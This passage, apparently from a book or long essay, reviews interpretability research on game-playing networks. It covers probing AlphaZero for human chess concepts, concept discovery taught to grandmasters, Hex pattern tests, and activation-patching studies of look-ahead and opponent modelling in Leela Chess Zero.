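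AlphaZero and people agree much more on the moves themselves. For the first 25,000 training steps, the network gave all first moves nearly equal probability. Around step 30,000, it quickly came to favour the two most popular human first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. After White advances the king's pawn, Black has 20 possible replies. The untrained network gave four replies popular with people a combined probability of 20%, as chance would predict, and this rose to 80% by about 60,000 steps. Many concepts became readable at roughly the same time. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed concepts such as material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening, though they infer this only from the timing.

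AlphaZero's preferences were less stable when two moves were about equally good. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White's bishop attacks a black knight on the third move. Black's two main replies are to push a pawn and challenge the bishop, or to bring out the other knight, which players call the Berlin Defence. Experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Many now rate the two replies equally. The policy heads from four training runs gave them these probabilities:

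| Training run | Pawn move | Berlin Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% |

The four runs split evenly between the two moves, though each strongly preferred one. The training loop probably magnifies small early differences, since the policy head guides the search and is then trained on its results. An engine's strong preference for one reply is therefore not necessarily evidence that the other is worse.

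### Whether the engine uses what the probes can read

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, so a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Imbalance, a Stockfish concept that adjusts the material score for particular combinations of pieces, seems to be an example. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the two heads, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value head's output. The network apparently computed something close to imbalance without using it directly to evaluate positions.

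*The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning inside neural networks, argues that only an intervention can settle whether a model uses such information. In an intervention, researchers change only the relevant activations and check whether the output changes as expected. If AlphaZero uses its king-safety activations to judge king safety, editing them to represent an exposed king should lower the value head's evaluation of the position. Even if it does, the edit might have disturbed the network in other ways, so *The Weight of Silence* uses six different interventions. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene on AlphaZero's activations, and their regressions on the value head are also correlational.

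Research on Hex came closer to testing whether an agent uses the concepts found inside it. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) studied AlphaZero-style agents that another researcher had trained on a 9 × 9 board. The main agent won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, which plays perfectly at this size. A perfect player would win every game as Black under the study's rules, so the agent was strong but fallible.

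Lovering and colleagues chose nine of the many useful patterns that Hex players have named. The simplest is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent plays in one of the cells, the owner plays in the other and the stones still connect. Other patterns guarantee a connection to the edge of the board, or decide who wins a ladder, a running chase similar to the one in Go. The team trained probes for all nine and set up boards to test whether the agent would play as each concept requires.

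AlphaZero's loss rewards a win after 50 moves as much as a win after 30, so the agent isn't trained to win quickly. In one position where it was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent's failure to use a bridge therefore doesn't show that it lacks the concept, because it may have another way to win. Lovering and colleagues therefore constructed positions in which using the pattern was the only way to win, with 100 examples for each test.

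As training progressed, both the full program and the policy network alone passed these tests more often for all seven patterns that help a player connect. The program's search found the concepts before the network learned to represent them, which fits a training loop in which the network learns to predict the search. A pass by the full program may therefore come from the search, especially early in training, so the policy network's results without search are better evidence that the network had learned the pattern.

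The other two patterns concern cells where a move is pointless. A dead cell, for example, cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Probes became better at detecting these patterns during training, but at the end of training the agent still played useless moves in about a quarter of the tests. The network may represent these concepts without using them. The useless moves are again hard to interpret, though, because a player who is already winning can usually fill a dead cell and still win.

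The Hex tests establish more than probes alone, since they show that the agent plays bridges correctly as well as containing information about them. They don't show whether the activations that the probe reads are the ones that produce the move. Finding out would take an intervention of the kind that *The Weight of Silence* describes.

### What a library of human concepts leaves out

Training a probe requires labels, and in the AlphaZero study people wrote the formulas that produced all of them. If the network had a thousand concepts and people shared two hundred of them, a perfect set of probes would find those two hundred without revealing that the other eight hundred exist. A high success rate therefore doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is human.

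Most concept scores stopped rising about halfway through the network, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that their library of concepts covers only the earlier layers. The later layers might be choosing moves or computing concepts for which nobody had written a formula. The team also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, to split the activations into a small number of recurring patterns. People could interpret several of these patterns, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Researchers have since used methods designed to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

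The probes were also trained on positions from human games, so they might depend on features that occur together in those games but not elsewhere. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network had not learned by self-play, but it plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six strategic concepts on standard positions and tested them on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The rules and principles are otherwise much the same, but memorised openings are useless.

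With the best type of probe, accuracy fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away), but only from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. This is possible, especially since the network also plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess. But the probes learned from standard positions too, so they may have caused part of the drop.

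In the same study, probes read concepts most accurately in the early layers, reaching about 85%, but accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien". Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that early layers still resemble the board, from which a probe can recover a good deal, while later layers keep mainly the information used to pick a move. A layer from which probes cannot read human concepts doesn't necessarily contain superhuman ones.

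The library also has no concept that describes a human opponent, such as how likely a club player is to miss a threat, so the study gives no evidence about whether AlphaZero models people.

### Why human concepts appear without human data

The overlap is unlikely to be entirely an artifact of the probes, even though people chose the concepts, labels and positions and then trained a probe to find a match. In control tests, the same probes did poorly on untrained networks and failed completely on random labels. In Hex, the agents also played in the way the concepts require. But the human labels probably make the match look closer than it is. A probe that finds something correlated with king safety will count as having found king safety, even if the network's version differs in important ways.

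A second possibility is that chess itself forces the overlap. A player who cannot tell whether the king is in check, or that a queen is worth more than a knight, will lose to one who can, so any training process that rewards winning will produce these concepts, in people or in networks. If this is right, the concepts should change when the rules do. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), AlphaZero learned nine variants of chess from scratch, each with a small rule change, and valued the pieces differently from one variant to another. The learning method stayed the same and the game changed, so the piece values must come at least partly from the game.

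AlphaZero's opening preferences support the same conclusion. When one move is clearly better than most others, AlphaZero chooses much as people do. In the Ruy Lopez, where two replies are about equally good, separate training runs came to prefer different ones.

A third explanation gives more weight to learning in general. The "natural abstraction hypothesis" in alignment research is that many different learners, faced with the same world, will arrive at the same high-level concepts because those summarize it most efficiently. Piece values, for example, compress a great deal of information into five numbers, so any learner with limited capacity has a reason to discover them, even though a player could in principle judge each position as a whole.

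A study of Go offers some evidence for this. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared a network trained to imitate human players with ELF OpenGo, the self-play engine built by Tian and colleagues. They collected about 9,500 full-size games with move-by-move comments from volunteer reviewers, and trained probes to predict from each network's activations which Go terms a comment would contain. For each term, they measured the chance that a probe ranks a position whose comment uses the term above one whose comment doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

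| Word | Network trained to imitate people | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack from the side on a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard corner sequence) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Atari (a threat to capture) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Up | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because some words are easier to predict from any reasonable representation of the board. For example, "pincer" refers to one distinctive arrangement of stones, while reviewers also use "up" in its everyday senses. The scores could therefore be highly correlated even if the two networks represented Go quite differently.

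The scores themselves are more informative than the correlation. The self-play network did slightly better than the imitation network on most words, although it had learned from no human moves. If human concepts got into networks mainly through human data, the self-play network should have done worse. The comparison isn't clean, because ELF OpenGo, the self-play network, is a much stronger player and the two networks received different information about the board. Tomlin and colleagues think the difference in board information may explain the gap for "ko".

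The game and the learner probably both contribute to the convergence on human concepts, and these studies cannot separate their effects well. Both explanations predict convergence when the concepts are useful for winning. The game's demands are not enough by themselves, since AlphaGo Zero took far longer to learn ladders in Go than human beginners do. A better test would be to check whether very different engines, trained separately, had all learned the same concepts that no person had labelled. If they had, this would support the natural abstraction hypothesis in a way that testing for a library of human concepts cannot.

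The answer affects how far the result extends beyond games. If the overlap comes mostly from chess, engineers can expect an AI trained without human data to share people's concepts only where it faces the same problem as people and is rewarded for the same things. Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner might well develop a concept of congestion, because crowded roads slow traffic under any plan. It would have much less reason to learn what makes a station pleasant to wait in, unless its objective included that.

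## Concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters did not have

McGrath and colleagues could find a concept in AlphaZero only if someone had already written a formula for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. All but one of the team had worked on the earlier study. They extracted candidate concepts from the network without human labels, filtered them, and tried to teach some of the remaining ones to four chess grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

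All four grandmasters solved more puzzles after the teaching than before. The study makes it plausible that AlphaZero has useful ideas that even the best players miss. But the ideas it describes look more like unusual combinations of familiar concepts than wholly foreign concepts. Schut and colleagues use the term "superhuman knowledge" for both kinds of idea.

### How the method finds a concept

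Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own search instead of the labels used to train a probe. The search chooses one line of play and rejects others that have lower value estimates or fewer visits. If a concept explains the choice, it should be more present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones, so the method looks for a direction in the network's activations that fits this pattern.

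Write *z*ₜ⁺ for the activations at one layer after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ for the activations after *t* moves of a rejected line. The concept vector **v** is the solution to

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}z_t^{-} \quad\text{for all } t \le T$$

Minimising the sum of absolute values keeps **v** sparse, as it did for the probes. The constraints require the concept to score at least as high at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

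A vector of all zeros meets every constraint as printed, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides of each constraint. Suppose the gap is 1, the layer has three activations and the lines are two moves long. After the first move, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the rejected line by 2, 1 and −1. After the second move, they exceed them by 2, −3 and 1. Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. The smallest vector that works is (0.5, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first activation represents.

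AlphaZero may also choose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, in which case the inequality is reversed. The team discarded pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

A real layer can have 16,384 activations, and a huge number of vectors will separate one short line from another. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the chosen line with several rejected lines, each of which branches off at a different move *j*:

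$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}z_{t,j}^{-} \quad\text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

This still gives only a few dozen constraints for a line of about ten moves, far too few to determine 16,384 weights. Finding a vector that satisfies them is therefore almost no evidence that AlphaZero has a concept there. Many of the vectors fit only the position they came from, so the evidence for the concepts has to come from the filters.

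### Filtering for late and teachable concepts

To narrow their search, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61%. They kept only positions from AlphaZero's games where the two policy heads favoured different moves, which left 3,974, according to their preprint. AlphaZero learned whatever separates the two versions late in training, so it is probably complex. It may still be familiar to people, since AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late in its training, and human beginners at Go know about those.

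Next came a test of whether one network could teach the concept to another. For each candidate vector, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Such a student can play chess but does not know this particular idea. It trained on some of the prototypes to reduce

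$$\text{loss} = \sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

where π is a network's list of move probabilities for position *x*, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The researchers then counted how often student and teacher chose the same move in prototypes the student had not seen.

In examples with a student from 16,000 training steps, teaching it with 50 passes through a small set of prototypes produced a level of agreement that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

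Student networks that trained on some prototypes of a concept did better on the others, which is good evidence that the prototypes have something in common. But these students improved more than the control students on random positions too, so the prototypes may also have been better training material in general.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, a figure that Schut and colleagues tie to the rule for choosing the student.

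### Measuring novelty against human games

The team tested whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack by running positions from both through AlphaZero's network and comparing the ranks of the resulting activations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of activations. If every position produced some mixture of the same two patterns, the rank would be 2.

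| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, the last before AlphaZero's network splits into its two heads, the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than those from grandmasters' games, about 5% more. The two sets of positions span almost the same number of directions at the input, so the difference doesn't arise simply because AlphaZero reaches a wider variety of positions.

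Schut and colleagues treat the rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and take the result as a reason to search these two layers. The result supports little more than that, because a direction is not necessarily a concept, and the rank is only the number of directions in a set of games, which doesn't show how many the two sets share. The two ranks at layer 19 add up to less than 16,384, so in principle the two sets could have no directions in common. Grandmasters' games may well contain directions that AlphaZero's games lack.

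The novelty filter does compare directions. It takes the *k* main directions in each set of games, **u**ʰ for human games and **u**ᵃ for AlphaZero's, and tries to rebuild the concept vector from each:

$$\text{novelty}(\mathbf{v}) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

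The first term is the part of the concept that the human directions fail to reproduce, and the second is the same measure for AlphaZero's directions. If the terms are 0.30 and 0.22, the score is 0.08. A concept passes if its score is positive for every value of *k* the team tried. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teaching test, and about 175 of those would also pass the filter.

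This is a weak test of novelty. Any positive score passes, however small, so a concept that human directions reproduce almost perfectly may still pass. The concepts also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so AlphaZero's directions presumably fit them better from the start. It would help to know how established human concepts, such as king safety, score on the same test.

A deeper problem is that the comparison is between what AlphaZero's network computes in positions from grandmasters' games and what it computes in positions from its own games, so it does not measure the grandmasters' thinking. Players understand many plans that they rarely carry out, because their opponents prevent them or because they judge the risk too high. Grandmasters could therefore know a concept that is missing from their games, and the best evidence on whether they do has to come from the players themselves.

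### A bishop move that provokes a weakness

In one of the puzzles, taken from an opening, White has a bishop to develop on the ninth move. The grandmaster put it on e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero plays it further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This reaches the same position as playing the bishop to e3 at once, except that Black has made an extra pawn move.

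That pawn move makes a later queen sacrifice work. In the line AlphaZero gives, Black castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White's queen recaptures on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, exposing the queen to Black's bishop. Instead of saving the queen, White takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop. By the conventional values, White has given up 9 points for 6. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 makes Black's king so vulnerable, and would be losing without it.

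In a second puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn close to White's own king. The grandmaster missed the idea in both puzzles and described the pawn advance in the second as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines.

The two puzzles have no obvious common element, as Schut and colleagues concede. In both, a modest move improves White's pieces and prepares an unusual sacrifice, but that description would fit a lot of good chess. The researchers also built a graph of how concept vectors relate, in which the concept behind these puzzles was linked to space and to recapturing pieces. Those links clarify the concept somewhat, but they don't explain why AlphaZero should treat these positions as examples of one idea.

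### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts, for a total of 13 across the study. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, counting the repeats. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

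| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The paper reports a gain of 6 percentage points for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 of 16 puzzles, or 44%. With 7 of 15, the gain is 9 points, so one puzzle in the total changes the gain by 3 points.

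Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the teaching and 47% afterwards. If the teaching had no effect, the probability of a difference this large would be 2–3%, according to a rough test that treats all the puzzles as independent. Excluding the first grandmaster, who solved none before the teaching, raises the probability to around 15%.

Schut and colleagues analysed the results by concept and found an average gain of 0.85 puzzles out of four, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to be consistent with their other figures. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the gains were spread as evenly as those counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.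 The teaching probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The study had no control group of players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to random positions instead of prototypes, although the student networks were tested with this control. Without it, the study can't rule out that the grandmasters learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked harder for strange moves the second time. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but a player who scores 0 out of 12 might still benefit from learning what kind of answer to look for.

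The scoring is another difficulty, because the "correct" move was the one AlphaZero chose. According to the preprint, a player who found that move for the wrong reason got no credit, which guards against lucky guesses but requires somebody to judge the reasoning. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its move will usually be good, but another move may be just as good, like the two replies in the Ruy Lopez that divided AlphaZero's training runs. Some of what the grandmasters learned could therefore have been one network's preference among equally good moves. The team made this less likely by discarding lines that the search rated about equally, but those ratings also come from AlphaZero.

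Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept and say that a larger one is needed. Other researchers could run one because the paper's supplement contains every puzzle, although AlphaZero's code, its games and the players' individual answers remain private. A second group of strong players could attempt the same puzzles after studying random AlphaZero positions.

### New concepts or new weightings of old ones

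Grandmasters know about provoking pawn weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they were surprised to see these ideas used together in positions where nobody would normally consider them. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop biases about which concepts matter in which positions. AlphaZero formed its own associations, which seem to make it value material less and switch more readily from one side of the board to the other. They also mention that AlphaZero assumes best play, while people make practical choices.

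In another of the paper's examples, White's queen and rooks are attacking an exposed black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue the attack, but AlphaZero moves the queen back to White's first row and begins to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to improve its position, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Moving pieces to better squares is a familiar idea, but doing it in the middle of an attack that appears to be working is unfamiliar.

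A simple model makes the distinction clearer. Suppose that a player's assessment of a position *x* is

$$\text{assessment}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, c_i(x)$$

where each *c*ᵢ is a concept, such as material or king safety, and *w*ᵢ(*x*) is its importance in that position. AlphaZero and a grandmaster could share every concept and still choose different moves because their weights differ. In the bishop puzzle, both can see that White is three points behind and that Black's king is exposed, and AlphaZero gives the second fact more weight. A new concept would be an additional *c*ᵢ that the grandmaster doesn't have at all.

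Most of the evidence in the paper can be explained at least as well by AlphaZero weighing known concepts differently as by it having additional ones. The finding still matters, because better weights win games, and grandmasters differ from club players largely in knowing when a principle fails. The difference between a new weighting and a new concept is also partly one of degree. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, is only a combination of two attacks, but chess players named it and teach it as a concept because it is useful so often. If AlphaZero's combinations recur as often, they may deserve names too. Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will make it sound like an old one, because the available words all refer to existing ideas.

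Researchers could test this more directly by trying to rebuild each of AlphaZero's concept vectors from the vectors for known human concepts and measuring what is left over. The remainder would set an upper limit on how much is new, because it would also include human ideas that nobody has yet turned into a formula.

A reviewer who shares an engine's concepts but disagrees about how much each one matters can still follow its reasons, for example that White gives up the queen because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The reviewer could not explain a plan this way if it depended on a wholly new concept.

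### People adopt the engines' ideas

The boundary between human and machine concepts also moves, because people study the engines. The paper's main example of machine-only knowledge is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all commentators said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

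The example is weak evidence about human-free training, because that version of AlphaGo had learned from human games. Those games presumably also made the estimate possible. AlphaZero has no such data, so it cannot learn that its own moves look odd to humans.

People have taken chess ideas from AlphaZero by studying its games. The preprint by Schut and colleagues mentions advancing the pawns at the edges of the board, and the book *Game Changer* analyses several of AlphaZero's recurring themes in detail. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, called AlphaZero an inspiration for his transformation as a player, according to the technology news site The Decoder. According to the Korean report *AI Advances After AlphaGo* (Jang, 2026), Lee Sedol said in September 2026 that Go had shown how fast human ability rises as people study AI. Lee described the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's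 leading player, as that between heaven and earth.

These players are unusually well placed to judge, but their impressions do not separate the influence of self-play engines from everything else that has changed. Professionals had studied with conventional engines for many years before AlphaZero. A stronger test would count how often top players pushed their edge pawns before and after DeepMind published AlphaZero's games, and compare the change with that for moves AlphaZero did not favour. Schut and colleagues cite earlier research on whether players have adopted AlphaZero's ideas, but describe the questions it raised as preliminary.

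If players widely adopt ideas from engines, a concept's novelty score will depend on the date of the human games used for comparison. The same concept in the same frozen network will look less novel against later games, because more players will be using it. Recent games will also be weaker evidence that people and engines reached an idea independently. If a new engine and today's grandmasters agree about edge pawns, for example, the grandmasters may have got the idea from an engine.

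### Teaching and checking

The grandmasters' progress is encouraging evidence that people can keep up with what an AI has learned, but weaker evidence that they could check its plans. In the study, AlphaZero's line was always the right answer, so the grandmasters had to understand it but never had to judge whether it was sound. Researchers could test that ability by mixing AlphaZero's real plans with flawed ones that looked equally strange, and counting how often the players could tell them apart.

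Chess also makes teaching unusually easy. MIT Technology Review discussed this in November 2026, in an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but it is hard to judge how complete it was. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to colleagues. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. He hopes other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

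A grandmaster who doubts an engine's queen sacrifice can play the position out against the engine as many times as it takes. City engineers can run a plan from Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner in simulation, but if the plan relies on something the simulation leaves out, they will learn whether it works only after building it.

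## Leela Chess Zero, its picture of the opponent, and its human-trained twin

Most of the detailed evidence about how a self-play engine represents its opponent comes from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, because anyone can download its networks and edit their activations. Leela is also among the strongest engines in the world. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 Elo points to its rating and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, the usual champion.

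Maia is a version of Leela that researchers trained on human games, so comparing the two gives an idea of what human data adds to the same kind of network.

The Leela network that researchers have studied most is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its input includes where each piece stands and whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent, but not either player's name or rating. The input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the network does not have to learn White's and Black's play separately.

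Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game, which could hint at the opponent's strength, since a player who has just given away a rook is probably weak. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues retrained the network to work from the current position alone. The retrained network solved puzzles as well as the original and played about evenly against it. Leela therefore gains little from the recent moves when it plays an equal, though this doesn't rule out a gain against weak players.

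### Future moves inside the network

Leela's policy head has reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site, without any search. Jenner and colleagues asked whether it does this by looking ahead within a single pass through the network or only by applying good rules of thumb.

Researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller Leela network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should contain information about the rook's move before White has moved the knight.

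The team tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move drops, that square held information the network needed. They measured the drop in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move.

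The square where Leela's follow-up move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it at the tenth layer lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The team also patched the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to cut the probability from 50% to 37%.

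They also found an attention head, a component that copies information between squares, that often carries information from the follow-up's square back to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe read the follow-up's destination from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. By intervening on the network as well as probing it, the team showed that Leela uses its information about future moves. This is stronger evidence than McGrath and colleagues had for AlphaZero's concepts.

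Leela's network showed weaker signs of the opponent's reply. Patching the square where the reply would land had no unusual effect, even in puzzles where that square differed from the first move's. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that the replies in their puzzles are mostly obvious, because the team had discarded any puzzle in which the small network gave the reply less than a 50% chance. The other is that removing the opponent's best defence from the calculation does not make Leela's first move look worse and, if anything, should make it look better.

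The network still contains information about the opponent's reply. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both sides. Probes identified the opponent's replies with high accuracy, usually best at about layer 13, but patching a reply's square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. The probes were less accurate on the opponent's second reply than on Leela's own move after it. Cruz suggests that the network may use the replies indirectly, in a way that patching does not capture well.

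Cruz also found signs that the network compares lines of play. In about 600 puzzles where the network had two leading candidates for the first move, disrupting the squares in one line often raised the probability of the other. Cruz acknowledges that none of this settles whether the network is planning or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

### What the network computes about the other side

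In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed the calculation through all the layers of a newer Leela network. They trained substitute layers that split the activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any square. They then changed individual features and recorded the effect on the move probabilities.

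In their main example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. One of the network's features, which marks squares the opponent's rook defends, was active on g7 but not on h7. When the team copied the activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network's choice therefore depends on what the opponent could do in reply.

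Lin and colleagues also list features that mark the opponent's knights and the squares where the opponent's queen threatens checkmate. None of the listed features describes how likely the opponent is to overlook something. This is only weak evidence that Leela has no such feature, because the list is a small selection and many other features remain hard to interpret.

In the same example, Leela gave a checkmate in one a probability of only 28.8%, though a grandmaster-level network should strongly favour such a move. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to a pawn in front of White's own king. When they switched off the feature that detects this pawn, the probability rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

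Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same tendency. They sent each layer's activations straight to the policy head to see which move the network would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles that met Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty, the network had the right move at an earlier layer but not in its final output. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. A probe could read Leela's follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

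A sacrifice is required in 87% of these "forgotten" puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favored safety. Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

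This caution may reflect an assumption that the opponent is strong. In self-play, the opponent is as strong as Leela and generally carries out a threat when it can, so a general habit of caution would help. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the caution to the training games, but they did not test whether the opponent's strength was the cause. Training a second Leela network on games against weaker opponents and checking whether it forgets fewer sacrifices could test this.

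### The opponent as a copy of the engine

During a search, Leela predicts the opponent's reply as AlphaZero does, by running its own network on the position after its move. The board now faces the opponent, so the network treats the reply as a move of its own. Write *p*(*b* | *s*) for the probability that the policy head gives to move *b* in position *s*, and *s*ₐ for the position after Leela plays *a*. The two kinds of prediction are then

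$$\text{Leela's opponent model: } p(b \mid s_a) \qquad\qquad \text{a human model: } h(b \mid s_a, r)$$

where *r* is the rating of the person on the other side and *h* is a function fitted to what people actually play. Leela's formula has no *r*. It also has no second function, because *p* is the function that proposes Leela's own moves.

The search then refines this first guess. On the opponent's turn, it favours replies that are good for the opponent, so most simulations end up following the best reply it finds. In effect, Leela assumes that the opponent will play the move Leela would play after the same amount of search.

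Whether to leave a pawn as bait depends on the model of the opponent. Suppose the trap is worth 0.8 if it works and −0.1 if it fails. Leela might give the opponent a 2% chance of falling for it, which makes the trap worth about −0.08, while a human-trained model that puts the chance at 70% would value it at 0.53.

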